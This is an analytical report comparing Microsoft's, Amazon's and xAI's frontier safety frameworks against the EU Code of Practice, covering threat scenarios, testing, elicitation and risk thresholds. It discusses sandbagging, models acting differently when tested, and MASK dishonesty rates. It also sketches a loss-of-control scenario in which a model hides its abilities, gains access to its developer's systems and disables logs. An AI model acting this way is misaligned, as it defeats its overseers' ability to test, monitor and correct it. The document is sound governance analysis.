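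Leaving the attacker unspecified matters because a company has to know who it is worried about before it can decide what to test and which safeguards to rely on. A beginner might need help with all five steps, so blocking any one of them could be enough to stop the attack, but a trained virologist might need help with only one, and the filters on the other four would then make no difference.

Microsoft's framework has nearly the opposite strengths. Its descriptions of CBRN risk distinguish between experts, people with some scientific training and people with little skill, and between known and new threats. They do not explain how any of these people would get from asking a model a question to obtaining a weapon. Amazon's framework gives one short description of each kind of risk, such as a non-expert being able to reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon. Both frameworks mention threat models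 or threat modelling, but neither sets out a threat model.

On paper, the Code demands little of a scenario. Its glossary defines one simply as a scenario in which a systemic risk might materialise, Measure 2.2 requires only an appropriate number and level of detail, and companies do not have to publish their scenarios. On a generous reading, Microsoft's and Amazon's short descriptions are rudimentary scenarios for the risks they tracked. But the Code requires scenarios for every identified risk, and none of the companies had any for harmful manipulation. xAI said it was still working on similar steps for cyberattacks, and called the exact scenarios for loss of control "speculative and difficult to precisely specify".

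Despite that difficulty, xAI could still write a scenario, because a scenario need not be a forecast. The scenario could describe a model that hides its abilities during testing, gains access to its developer's computers after release and disables the logs that would reveal what it was doing. xAI could then ask whether its own model has the skills and tendencies to do this, and whether the company's safeguards would stop it. Without a scenario this concrete, xAI's measurements of deception are hard to interpret, because it is unclear which dangerous behaviour they are supposed to predict.

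### What the 2026 versions added

In February 2026 Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its tracked capabilities, with definitions close to the Code's, and gave the final Code as one of its reasons. It kept advanced autonomy as a separate entry with its thresholds unchanged, which suggests that it regards autonomy and loss of control as different risks. The appendix on thresholds lists the two new risks but sets no thresholds for them. Microsoft says it is still researching how to test for them and how much risk to accept.

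Microsoft also added much of the missing detail about its process. It now lists the ways it identifies new risks, including open-ended red-teaming, literature reviews and incident monitoring, and commits to risk models that cover attackers, scenarios, technical bottlenecks, likelihood and severity. It dropped its promise to revisit the list of risks "frequently". Amazon still used its original three categories when it assessed Nova 2.0 Lite, a later model.

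xAI (2026) adopted all four specified risks in a new framework that took effect on 30 June, together with an identification process that closely follows the Code's. It says that it has developed scenarios covering the causes, possible harms and mitigations of its most significant risks. Harmful manipulation is the only one of the four without its own subsection, and the subsection on CBRN no longer lists the five steps. xAI's new framework therefore matches the Code much better on paper, but gives outsiders less detail about how an attack might happen.

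## When and how thoroughly did the frameworks require models to be tested?

Microsoft promised tests at fixed points in a model's development and every six months after that, which is close to the Code's timetable. Amazon promised tests during training, before release and before major updates. xAI named its tests more precisely than the other two but committed to very little about when it would run them. None of the three frameworks estimated how likely a model was to cause severe harm, or how much harm it might do.

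### What the Code requires

Measure 1.2 sets two levels of assessment. At the first level, a company runs light tests, often automated, throughout a model's life at "trigger points" it chooses. For example, it might test after each doubling of training computation or whenever it gives a new group of users access. If the results look worrying, the company investigates further.

The second level is a full assessment, which covers the full cycle of identifying, analysing and accepting or reducing risks. A company must complete one before a model goes on the market, and another whenever something seriously undermines its reasons for accepting the model's risks. Examples from Samwald and colleagues include further training, access to new tools and a serious incident involving a similar model. If a deliberate change to the model triggers the new assessment, the company must finish it before releasing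 the change. It must also reassess its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as for a model that has not changed.

Commitment 3 divides the analysis of each risk into five parts:

1. Gather information that does not depend on the model, for instance from research, past incidents, forecasts and interviews with experts.
2. Evaluate the model, including with open-ended tests that might reveal unexpected behaviour.
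3. Model the risk, by working out how it could lead from the model to actual harm.
4. Estimate the probability and severity of that harm.
5. Monitor the model after release.

Appendix 3 sets standards for the evaluations in a full assessment. Results must be accurate and reproducible, and must hold outside the test setting. Testers must also draw out everything the model can do ("elicitation"), because a low score can result from poor prompts, refusals or deliberate underperformance ("sandbagging") as well as a lack of ability. They therefore have to match the skill of the attackers the company is worried about and give the model the tools its users are likely to give it.

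The company must also test whether people can get around its safeguards. It must give its testers enough staff, computing power and access, including, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days of testing for most risks and methods.

### The frameworks compared

| | Microsoft | Amazon | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers all models with systemic risk | Partly met | Partly met | Met |
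| Light tests at set points | Met | Partly met | Not met |
| Full assessment before release | Partly met | Met | Partly met |
| New assessment after material changes | Partly met | Partly met | Not met |
| Elicitation | Met | Partly met | Not met |
| Tests of safeguards | Partly met | Met | Met |
| Enough time and resources for testers | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Estimates of probability and severity | Partly met | Not met | Not met |
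| Monitoring after release | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |

A framework doesn't have to specify how many days testers get, so the row on time and resources may not reflect how long they had in practice. None of the three companies promised testers four weeks or more, but all three may have given them that long.

### Which models did the frameworks cover?

Suppose Microsoft trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, all in pre-training. That is three times the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the AI Act presumes that the model carries systemic risk. Microsoft then has to carry out a full assessment unless it can rebut the presumption.

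Under Microsoft's framework, the same model is below the 10^26 trigger for automatic screening, so Microsoft would screen it only if its teams were optimising it for frontier capabilities or otherwise expected it to have them. In a footnote, Microsoft defines a model as having these capabilities if it makes a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one of six general abilities, such as scientific reasoning or software engineering, or is beyond the frontier in most of them. A model that only equalled the best existing models would not qualify, although it would have high-impact capabilities under the AI Act.

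This definition also determines which models get further tests. Microsoft's screening measures only the six general abilities, and the company tests for CBRN, cyber and autonomy risks only if the screening shows frontier capabilities. Microsoft could therefore release a model as capable as its strongest rivals without the framework requiring a test for weapons risks, though the company's wider governance programme might lead to one.

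Microsoft could argue that such a model adds little risk, since people can already use rival models. On similar reasoning, the Code relaxes some duties for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, but only if the company has good insight into the reference model and no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Companies usually have that insight only into their own models. Microsoft compared its models with the industry's frontier, which could include competitors' models whose risks it did not know.

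Microsoft's trigger creates another gap because it counts only pre-training computation. If Microsoft used 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for later training, the total would be 13 times the EU threshold, but the model would still fall below Microsoft's trigger. The company acknowledged that pre-training computation is an imperfect guide to performance and promised to revisit the figure.

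Amazon's framework applies to the "frontier models" the company develops, but does not define the term. In its submission to the OECD, Amazon said that it assesses its Nova models against the framework's thresholds. This suggests that Amazon reads the term fairly broadly, but the framework would also allow a narrower reading.

xAI had the widest scope, because its framework covered "AI models such as Grok" and set no minimum size or capability. It even ran its safety tests on Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming.

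Microsoft closed much of its gap in the 2026 version of its framework by screening every model that falls under the frontier rules of laws such as the AI Act, so the model in the example would now be screened. But Microsoft still reserves the deeper tests for models "demonstrating frontier capabilities", a phrase it no longer defines.

### When did the tests have to take place?

Microsoft screened models during pre-training, after it and before deployment, and then at least every six months. The company said it repeated the screening because a model can become more capable through fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) or new tools. It also repeated the deeper assessment at least every six months for models that reached it.

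Testing on a fixed schedule can miss sudden changes, though. If Microsoft connected a released model to powerful new tools in the second month, its framework did not clearly require another test until the sixth. Amazon had the better rule for this case, because it promised to re-evaluate a released model before any major update that could meaningfully improve its capabilities. But Amazon set no regular interval, so a model that received no such update might never be tested again, even if outsiders found new ways to misuse it.

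xAI set limits that its models had to meet for deployment, which implies testing before release, and said it would reassess cyber risks in future releases. It did not commit to tests during training or to a new assessment when a released model changed.

Grok 4, which xAI released without a model card, shows why the timing matters. Microsoft's *Grok 4*, a page in its model catalogue, gives the release date as 9 July 2025. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks later, and does not make clear which tests came before the release. xAI was more explicit about its next model. According to its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), xAI ran the tests before release, some on the final version and others on a nearly final one.

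In 2026 Microsoft added a screening after post-training (the later stages of training) and began repeating its deeper assessments after material changes instead of every six months. xAI now promises a full assessment at least once a year and says it "may" also run smaller tests after triggers such as a serious incident or a model update. The Code, by contrast, makes light tests compulsory and sets a six-month interval for a company's most capable models.

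### How hard did the testers have to try?

Microsoft's passage on elicitation closely resembled the Code's. Microsoft promised "concerted efforts" to find a model's full capabilities, including fine-tuning the model for the task, improving the prompts, connecting it to useful tools and having several copies work together. These efforts were meant to reflect the resources of the relevant attackers. Microsoft did not mention sandbagging, but the omission is small because fine-tuning is one of the techniques the Code suggests for countering it.

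Microsoft also required each evaluation to include a statement on the method's robustness and any doubts about its validity. This would help readers distinguish strong evidence that a model is safe from a weak test that found nothing.

After adding safeguards, Microsoft would test the model again to check that its risk had fallen to low or medium, but it did not specify that this test would include attempts to break the safeguards. xAI did promise to keep testing its models against jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) and against attempts to hijack them.

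Amazon's framework clearly set out two stages of testing. "Maximal capability evaluations" would find the outer limits of what a model could do, and a "safeguards evaluation" would then check whether Amazon's protections were adequate. Amazon planned to combine automated tests, expert red-teaming and uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model. But it did not explain how it would find a model's outer limits.

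### What did Amazon do with Nova Premier?

Amazon soon published an example of the procedure in use. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) tested what was then Amazon's most capable model against all three thresholds and concluded that it was safe to release.

The CBRN tests of Amazon's Nova Premier began with question sets on hazardous knowledge and laboratory procedures. The model did only slightly better than its predecessor, Nova Pro, on multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry. It improved much more on laboratory procedures, where the score for correcting faulty protocols rose from 34% to 48% on one test and from 10% to 23% on another.

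An outside firm, Nemesys Insights, then gave the model 120 prompts on biology, and three experts scored each response. Nova Premier refused 17% of the prompts, partly deflected 18% and directly answered the other 65%, or 78 prompts. The experts had marked 44 of those 78 as questions the model should definitely not answer. Its direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that Nova Premier routinely showed an ability that was necessary, but not sufficient, to cross the threshold for biological weapons.

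The threshold in Amazon's framework depends on whether a non-expert could reliably produce and deploy a weapon with the model's help. Nemesys did not compare people who had the model with people who did not, so this was not the uplift study that the framework describes. The prompts also left out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Krishna and colleagues tested for cyber risks with 40 hacking puzzles, in which the model must break into a system or crack a code to find a hidden piece of text. Nova Premier knew more about security than Nova Pro but solved no more puzzles. Amazon's security teams also tried to get Nova Premier to write malware that evades detection and to find unknown vulnerabilities in software. They judged that it met the safety requirements, partly because the model or its content filters blocked advanced requests.

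The filters make these results hard to interpret. In one puzzle, they stopped Nova Premier just before it produced the final attack code, so the test did not show whether the code would have worked. Blocked requests are good evidence in a safeguards evaluation, but a maximal capability evaluation is supposed to show what an attacker could do after getting past the filters. Amazon's framework separates the two kinds of evaluation, but the published tests partly merged them.

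The team tested for automated AI research with RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning tasks. In one task, Nova Premier had to repair a damaged language model. It diagnosed much of the problem but submitted a model that did not run. METR reviewed six tasks and found that every solution either did not work or was much worse than the reference solution.

The team also ran 100 simulations in which several copies of the model worked together or competed. Other AI models acted as judges and flagged behaviour for review in 56% of the scenarios, compared with 33% for Nova Pro. Amazon reviewed the flagged behaviour and found that none of it crossed a threshold.

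METR agreed that Nova Premier was below the threshold for AI research, and doubted that better prompting or modest fine-tuning would change this. But safety filters had been active during the simulations, so METR recommended repeating some of the tests without them to rule out sandbagging.

The conclusion is most convincing for AI research, where the model was far from the threshold, and least convincing for biology. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) later reported that Nova Premier scored 30% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures practical problem-solving in a virology laboratory. Expert virologists average 22.1%. The 2025 paper did not include this test.

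Amazon's testing of Nova 2.0 Lite was more thorough. Nemesys ran a study with nearly 800 participants and found that the model was below the overall CBRN threshold but meaningfully improved the planning of radiological attacks. Amazon responded by adding filters and monitoring. It also gave METR information that helped rule out severe under-elicitation in the tests of the model's ability to do AI research.

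### What did xAI's benchmarks measure?

xAI's framework listed public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Besides the VCT, it named:

- WMDP, multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity
- BioLP-bench, which asks a model to find the mistake in a laboratory protocol
- Cybench, a collection of 40 hacking puzzles
- MASK, which measures whether a model lies under pressure

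Naming the tests lets outsiders repeat them and compare models. Amazon used several of the same ones, so it is possible to set Grok 4 beside Nova Premier:

| | Nova Premier | Grok 4 | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 84% | 87% | 61% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 66% | 83% | 43% |
| BioLP-bench | 23% | 47% | 38% |
| VCT | 30% | 60% | 22% |
| Cybench, without guidance | 2.5% | 43% | not given |

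The Grok 4 figures are for the version that xAI offers to developers, and the human baselines for WMDP come from xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). Small differences mean little because the two companies used different set-ups. For example, xAI used only the text questions in the VCT. On Cybench, Nova Premier solved one puzzle and Grok 4 solved about 17, a gap too large to dismiss.

xAI's practice was better than its framework on one important point. It removed Grok 4's safeguards before measuring dangerous capabilities, so refusals should not have lowered the scores much. The framework had not promised this, or any other form of elicitation. xAI also tested Grok 4's powers of persuasion, which the framework left out. In this test, a game called MakeMeSay, Grok 4 tried to trick a weaker model into saying a codeword and succeeded 12% of the time. That is very little evidence about whether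 it could manipulate large numbers of people.

Most of these benchmarks test knowledge and troubleshooting rather than the ability to carry out an attack. Some were also becoming too easy. For its screening tests, Microsoft accepted only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%. Grok 4 scored between 79% and 87% on the three parts of WMDP, which left little room to detect further progress. xAI said it regularly reviewed its benchmarks and might replace them, but it set no standard for when to do so.

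### Did anyone estimate the risk?

A capability score is not an estimate of risk. If one company offers a model to a few vetted laboratories and another releases an equally capable model to the public, the two models get the same score on the VCT, but the second is much riskier because more people could try to misuse it. An estimate under Measure 3.4 would also have to account for how often attackers would succeed without the model, whether the safeguards would stop them and how much damage a successful attack would do.

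Of the three companies, Microsoft came closest to requiring a risk estimate. Its "holistic risk assessment" considered factors outside the model, including social institutions and what people could already do with other tools. Microsoft then rated each capability as a low, medium, high or critical risk. The Code accepts qualitative scores of this kind, but Microsoft defined its levels by what a model can do, without stating how likely harm was or how much there would be.

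Amazon assessed only whether a model had crossed a threshold. xAI was most concerned about events causing a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage, but those figures measure how severe an event would be, not how likely Grok was to contribute to one. In its model card, xAI concluded that Grok 4 presented a "low risk" overall, but did not show how it had weighed probability against severity.

Under the Code, a company could estimate the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic as "unlikely, with very high impact", if it used state-of-the-art methods to reach that judgement. It would not need to give a precise probability, which companies can reasonably say nobody has enough data to calculate. A company that releases a model has already judged the risk to be low enough. Writing down the estimate would let others check the assumptions behind that judgement.

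Microsoft and xAI have since moved closer to the Code. In their 2026 frameworks, Microsoft includes severity and likelihood in its risk models, and xAI promises to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each risk it identifies.

### What happened after release?

Measure 3.5 requires companies to keep collecting evidence on whether a model's risks are still acceptable. They can use feedback from users, reports of incidents, bug bounties (rewards for finding flaws) or studies of how people use the model. A company that builds its own products on the model has to monitor the model in those products too. Companies must also give independent evaluators free access, which none of the three companies promised in its framework.

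Microsoft monitored for abuse and let employees, customers and outsiders report concerns. It was also developing ways to study models in use and to check whether safeguards worked in practice. Amazon had procedures for responding to reported safety incidents, and its threat teams were learning to track how advanced attackers tried to bypass AI models' security. xAI relied mainly on watching public conversations with Grok on X.

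None of the companies specified which findings would lead to a new risk assessment. If users discovered a reliable jailbreak a month after release, all three would probably try to fix it. The Code would also require the company to consider whether the jailbreak undermined its original reasons for releasing the model and, if so, to carry out a new full assessment.

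## Did the frameworks say how much risk was too much?

Microsoft and Amazon each described capabilities that would make a model too risky to release without further safeguards, but mostly in terms too vague to measure. xAI set two exact limits, neither of them on a model's capabilities, and about a week later it launched a model that exceeded one of them. The Code requires companies to forecast when their models will reach the next level of danger, but none of the three did so.

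### How a company has to draw the line

Commitment 4 makes a company decide in advance how much risk it will accept. In Measure 4.1, Samwald and colleagues require the company to define risk tiers for each systemic risk it has identified, on three conditions:

- The tiers describe what a model can do. They may also take in its propensities, estimates of the risk or other suitable measures.
- The company can measure whether a model has reached a tier.
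- The model has not yet reached at least one of the tiers.

The last condition keeps the scale useful, because once a model has passed the highest tier, no tier is left to trigger a reassessment as the model improves.

If tiers do not suit a risk, a company may use other acceptance criteria, but it must set tiers based on capabilities for all four specified risks.

The company must then explain how it uses the tiers to judge each risk and the model's overall risk, and why this keeps those risks acceptable. Reaching a high tier does not automatically rule out a release. A company might accept a model capable of helping someone build a weapon if safeguards reliably prevent it from doing so, but the company has to justify that conclusion.

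It also has to leave a safety margin. Suppose a company decides that a model is too dangerous to release if it enables 30% of novices to complete a certain laboratory task, and in a trial 28% succeed. The testers may have missed some of the model's ability, new tools may make it more capable after release, and users may find a way around its filters. The margin has to allow for all three, so the company might treat any result above 20% as too high.

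Under Measure 4.2, a company may develop, release or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If they are not, or if the company can foresee that they soon won't be, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going any further.

Under Measure 1.1, the framework must also include an account of outside influence and forecasts of when the company will reach new tiers. Each forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must state its assumptions.

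| | Microsoft | Amazon | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tiers for all four specified risks | Partly met | Partly met | Not met |
| Measurable tiers | Partly met | Partly met | Not met |
| A tier not yet reached | Met | Met | Not met |
| Reasons why the criteria keep risk acceptable | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Judgement of overall risk | Partly met | Not met | Not met |
| Safety margin | Partly met | Not met | Not met |
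| Going ahead only if risk is acceptable | Met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Forecasts for the next tier | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Account of outside influence | Not met | Not met | Not met |

The second and third rows cover only the risks that a company tracked. Microsoft and Amazon had no tiers for harmful manipulation, and their tiers for autonomy and automated AI research covered only part of the risk of loss of control.

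### What did xAI's two limits measure?

xAI was the only one of the three companies to state its acceptance criteria as numbers. It would deploy a system only if the system:

- answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, in a set of biology and chemistry questions that xAI had developed with SecureBio
- had a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on MASK, the test of whether a model lies under pressure

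The first limit measures safeguards. A model that knows little virology and one that could guide a user through difficult laboratory work would both pass if each refused 97 out of 100 restricted questions, although the second would be far more dangerous once a user found a way around its refusals. The limit would also give xAI no warning as its models became more capable. xAI did not specify whether the limit applied when users were actively trying to break the safeguards.

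According to the Frontier Model Forum, companies typically apply a capability threshold first, asking whether a model has abilities that could enable extreme harm without additional safeguards. They then apply a risk threshold, asking whether they can accept the risk of training or deploying it. The Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reports that most published thresholds for biology were variations on whether the model would significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. xAI set a risk threshold but no capability threshold.

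Grok 4 had scored well above expert virologists on the VCT, so xAI could reasonably assume that its models were dangerous and concentrate on preventing misuse. It did not need a capability tier to justify filters it already had. But it would need one to recognise when a model had become so capable that answering even 1 in 20 restricted questions was too many.

The second limit applies to a propensity, dishonesty, which is measured with MASK. MASK first uses a neutral question to find out what the model believes, then pressures the model to give a different answer. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

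The Code allows a company to include propensities in its tiers, but only alongside capabilities. The limit was also lenient, because a model could lie on 49% of the questions and still pass. It might not answer the other 51% honestly either, since evasive answers and refusals do not count as lies. Grok 2, an older xAI model, lied on 63% of the questions and answered only 14% honestly.

Critics also doubted that MASK reveals much about loss of control. A model that makes things up because its instructions call for salesmanship is being too obedient, whereas the greater worry is a model that pursues its own aims. Such a model might behave honestly whenever it suspected a test. xAI acknowledged that a model may change its behaviour if it recognises that it is being tested.

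xAI had no limit for cyberattacks. Outside testers had found its models less capable than a human professional at realistic hacking tasks, and xAI therefore relied on training them to refuse. This reasoning came close to a capability tier. If xAI had promised stronger safeguards for any model that reached professional level, it would have had one.

Stelling and colleagues gave xAI some credit for two other figures, a hundred deaths and $1 billion in damage. They treated these as a partial statement of risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. xAI scored 13% in this area, behind Meta at 22% and OpenAI at 16%, while all the other companies scored below 10%. Even 13% looks generous, because xAI didn't say what probability of that much harm it would accept.

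The same researchers found that no company had set a measurable limit for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. That seems too harsh on xAI, since its maximum answer rate of 1 in 20 is measurable, even if outsiders cannot check it on xAI's internal questions.

### The numbers that xAI dropped

In its draft of February 2025, xAI had suggested limits on how well Grok could perform on six tests of dangerous knowledge and skills. It presented them only as examples and planned to choose the real ones later. Five of the six can be set beside later results:

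| | Example limit in draft | Comparison given in draft | Grok 4 | Grok Code Fast 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 15% | 22.1% (expert virologists) | 60% | 28.7% |
| WMDP, biology | 65% | 82.2% (GPT-4) | 87% | 72.0% |
| BioLP-bench | 20% | 38.4% (human experts) | 47% | 19.9% |
| Cybench | 30% | 35% (leading model in 2024) | 43% | 22.5% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 50% | 55.3% (GPT-4) | 79% | 62.1% |

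Grok 4 exceeded all five example limits, and the smaller Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded three. xAI measured these scores with safeguards removed, and the draft did not specify whether the limits applied before or after safeguards, so the scores don't show that either model would have failed under the draft. Existing models already scored above most of the limits, so xAI may have meant them to apply to a model that refuses dangerous questions. In that case, the draft limits would also have been a test of safeguards.

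Still, the draft gave the thresholds a firmer role than the final version did. In the draft, xAI wrote that its safeguards would be adequate "only if" Grok's performance was within the stated thresholds. In the final version, it wrote that the extent of some safeguards "may depend" on benchmark results.

The draft also set broader limits for loss of control. Besides using MASK, xAI proposed to test whether a model valued gaining power, spreading systems similar to itself or protecting its values from modification. These propensities are closer to the Code's description of loss of control than lying under pressure, which MASK tests, although that is a propensity too. In August, xAI kept only the MASK limit and gave no reason for dropping the others.

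### The case of Grok Code Fast 1

xAI dated its final framework 20 August 2025. On 28 August it announced a new model for programming in xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1* (2025), adding that it had quietly released the model the week before under the codename "sonic". The first release therefore took place in the same week as the framework. In the model card, dated 26 August, xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on MASK. The limit in the framework was 50%.

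xAI did not mention the limit in the model card, but it gave three reasons for thinking the result acceptable:

1. The high rate might come partly from safety training, which taught the model to answer every question that did not show a clear intention to do something prohibited.
2. The model was for coding, and xAI did not expect many people to use it as a general assistant.
3. It was less capable than Grok 4 in every category of dangerous capability that xAI measured, so xAI considered the overall risk of malicious use and loss of control to be low.

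Critics replied that the framework contained no exception for coding models or for weaker ones. They also questioned why coding should be less relevant to loss of control. A coding agent runs programs, edits files and may work for long periods without anyone checking each step, so its users need to be able to trust its reports.

xAI's first reason may explain the result, but does not make it safer. The second is weak, because xAI acknowledged in the same model card that people could use the model for general chat, and gave this as its reason for running most of the same tests as for Grok 4. It could have argued that MASK, which it ran outside the model's usual coding set-up, says little about how the model behaves while programming. It would then have needed a different test for coding models, and it did not offer one.

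The third reason is the strongest, because a dishonest model can do less damage if it is bad at breaking into computers, and Grok Code Fast 1 solved about half as many hacking puzzles as Grok 4. Under the Code, a company could define tiers that accept more dishonesty from models below a certain level of hacking skill, but xAI would have had to set that level in advance. Instead it set one limit for all systems and explained afterwards why exceeding it did not matter.

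xAI described the MASK limit as its "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment", and it deployed a system that did not meet the criteria. But it had introduced all its thresholds as ones it "may utilize", and had written that for some types of release, the expected benefits might outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark. With these two qualifications, xAI could claim to have followed its framework whatever the test result was.

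Readers could not check the other limit either, because it applied to the questions developed with SecureBio, and xAI gave no result for those in the model card for Grok Code Fast 1. xAI did report that the model answered none of the harmful requests in a general refusal test and carried out 17% of the malicious tasks in AgentHarm, a test for models that use tools.

Whether a model passed could depend on how the company ran the test. *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page in Microsoft's model catalogue, gives a later model's dishonesty rate as 47% when it reasons before answering and 63% when it does not, so the model passed in the first setting and failed in the second. xAI had not specified which setting counted. When it revised its framework in December 2025, it still kept both limits in the same words, and again promised further thresholds without adding any.

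### Is "meaningful uplift" measurable?

Microsoft rated each tracked capability as a low, medium, high or critical risk. A model could be released at low or medium risk, while high or critical risk required further review and safeguards. The most important line was therefore between medium and high. For CBRN weapons, the four levels were:

- Low: the model refuses to help or repeats publicly available information.
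- Medium: it gives some assistance to an expert, someone with PhD-level education in a related field, in developing a known threat.
- High: it gives "meaningful uplift" to an expert working on a new threat, or to someone with a general scientific or technical education working on a known one.
- Critical: it gives meaningful uplift to an expert working on a highly dangerous new threat, or makes it significantly easier for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known one.

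These are capability tiers of the kind the Code calls for, and they describe different attackers in more detail than Amazon's thresholds do. But they include an expert working on a known threat only at the medium level, so a model could give such a person a great deal of help and still be rated below high risk.

Uplift is the difference a model makes to what someone can do. Suppose that in an uplift study, 10 out of 100 science graduates complete a harmless stand-in for a weapons task without the model, and 18 out of 100 do so with it. The measured uplift is eight percentage points, but Microsoft did not give a cut-off for "meaningful" uplift, so two careful reviewers could disagree about whether the model was a medium or a high risk.

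Microsoft's levels for autonomy were easier to apply. A low-risk model could do software tasks that take a person less than an hour, a medium-risk one could do tasks of a few hours, and a high-risk one could do several days' worth of general work. Researchers can time people on a set of tasks and see which ones the model completes. But Microsoft didn't say how often the model had to succeed, so it is unclear whether a model that completes half of its day-long tasks has the capability.

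Its cyber levels depended on similar judgements. A high-risk model would meaningfully help a low-to-medium-skilled attacker who was planning highly disruptive attacks, for instance by finding chains of unknown software flaws. A critical-risk model would enable a low-skilled attacker to find and exploit "major vulnerabilities", or an expert to defeat well-defended targets with new methods.

Microsoft defended its qualitative thresholds, saying they offer flexibility across different models and contexts while the science is still developing. xAI's draft illustrates the danger of choosing numbers too soon. Its limit of 65% on the biology part of WMDP would have done little to identify unusually dangerous models, because GPT-4, an older model, had already scored 82%. A company that publicly commits to a poor threshold may also start training its models to pass the test.

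However, the Code requires measurable tiers, which need not be numerical scores. "Tasks that take a few hours" is measurable without naming a benchmark. Microsoft could also have kept its general wording and promised to set a cut-off for each model before testing began. That would have let it choose better tests while preventing it from deciding what "meaningful" meant after it had seen the results and had a release date to meet.

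Vague thresholds were common. Stelling and colleagues scored eight of the twelve companies at 10% or less for quantitative capability thresholds, and used "meaningful uplift" as their example of a vague threshold. OpenAI showed that a company can be more exact, even about a subject as difficult as AI that improves itself. One of its thresholds would be met if models advanced by a generation in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, and kept up that pace for several months.

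### Amazon's single thresholds

Amazon had one threshold for each risk instead of a scale:

- CBRN: "material uplift" that would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon
- cyber: material uplift that would enable a moderately skilled person, for example someone with an undergraduate understanding of hacking, to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation
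- automated AI research: replacing human researchers and fully automating the development of frontier models that pose severe risks

"Material" is no more exact than "meaningful", but Amazon named the outcome that the uplift had to produce and added a footnote explaining that controlled trials can measure uplift. This gave testers a clearer idea of what to look for, although Amazon did not say how often a non-expert had to succeed for the result to count as reliable.

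The same wording set the CBRN threshold high. If a model raised a non-expert's chance of building a weapon from 1% to 20%, the public would be in far more danger, but few people would call a 20% success rate reliable. On Microsoft's scale, that model might already be a high or critical risk. The threshold for AI research was also very high, because a model that automated nearly all of the work would not have reached it.

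Amazon's framework set only one threshold per risk, so it required no additional response to a model that was becoming dangerous but had not crossed that threshold. In one such case, Amazon added safeguards to Nova 2.0 Lite anyway, although Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) had found the model below the overall CBRN threshold. That decision was sensible, and a lower tier in the framework would have committed Amazon to it.

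None of the three companies explained why the risk remaining below its thresholds was acceptable. Amazon described its thresholds as capabilities that could cause significant harm if misused, which is a reason to worry about models above them but does not show that models below them are safe enough. Microsoft explained why its thresholds were qualitative, but not why society should accept "some assistance" to a weapons expert.

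### How much room for error did they leave?

Microsoft's paragraph about testing models again after adding safeguards has the phrase "safety buffer" in its heading but sets no buffer. Microsoft would check that the model's risk had fallen to low or medium, so a model at the very top of medium would pass.

Other parts of Microsoft's framework did allow for error. Its capability elicitation and six-monthly tests reduce the uncertainty from weak testing and later gains in capability, both of which the Code lists. But neither measure sets how far below the high-risk level a model should be when it goes on sale.

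Amazon and xAI left no safety margin below their thresholds. Amazon required its safeguards once a model met or exceeded a threshold, and treated a model just short of it like any other. Grok 4 Fast scored three percentage points under xAI's limit on dishonesty in one setting and 13 points over it in the other. A margin of even five points would have prompted xAI to look more closely at the lower score.

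The Code also requires a judgement of a model's overall risk, because several moderate risks can add up or make one another worse. For instance, a model that is fairly good at hacking and tends to deceive may be more dangerous than either trait alone suggests. Microsoft came closest to requiring this. It rated each capability separately, but before release its staff also had to argue that the benefits outweighed "any residual risk". Amazon considered each threshold separately. xAI summed up the risk of Grok Code Fast 1 as low in the model card, but its framework contained no method for reaching an overall judgement.

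### Would the companies have stopped?

Microsoft made the strongest promise, which was to pause both development and deployment if it could not sufficiently mitigate a risk. Its staff also had to show senior executives that a model's risk was low or medium before the model could be released. Together, these commitments meet the central requirement of Measure 4.2 for the risks that Microsoft tracked.

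Microsoft's commitments differ from the Code in two details. The pause begins when Microsoft identifies a risk it cannot handle, whereas a company following the Code must determine that the risks are acceptable before it continues development. Microsoft also did not explicitly promise to withdraw a model already on the market, although pausing deployment could reasonably include this.

Microsoft also weighed a model's benefits, which Measure 4.2 does not mention, but this did not loosen its limit on risk. Staff had to show both that the risk was low or medium and that the benefits outweighed the remaining risk. A high-risk model would fail the first condition however useful it was, so weighing benefits could only stop releases that would otherwise have gone ahead.

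Under xAI's framework, benefits could be a reason to release a model despite a bad result. xAI gave the example of a model that posed a high risk of some kinds of cyber misuse but helped defenders more than attackers. Giving such a model only to trusted defenders might well reduce the total harm, and the Code lets companies restrict access for this purpose. But xAI did not confine the exception to such cases or describe how it would estimate the benefits.

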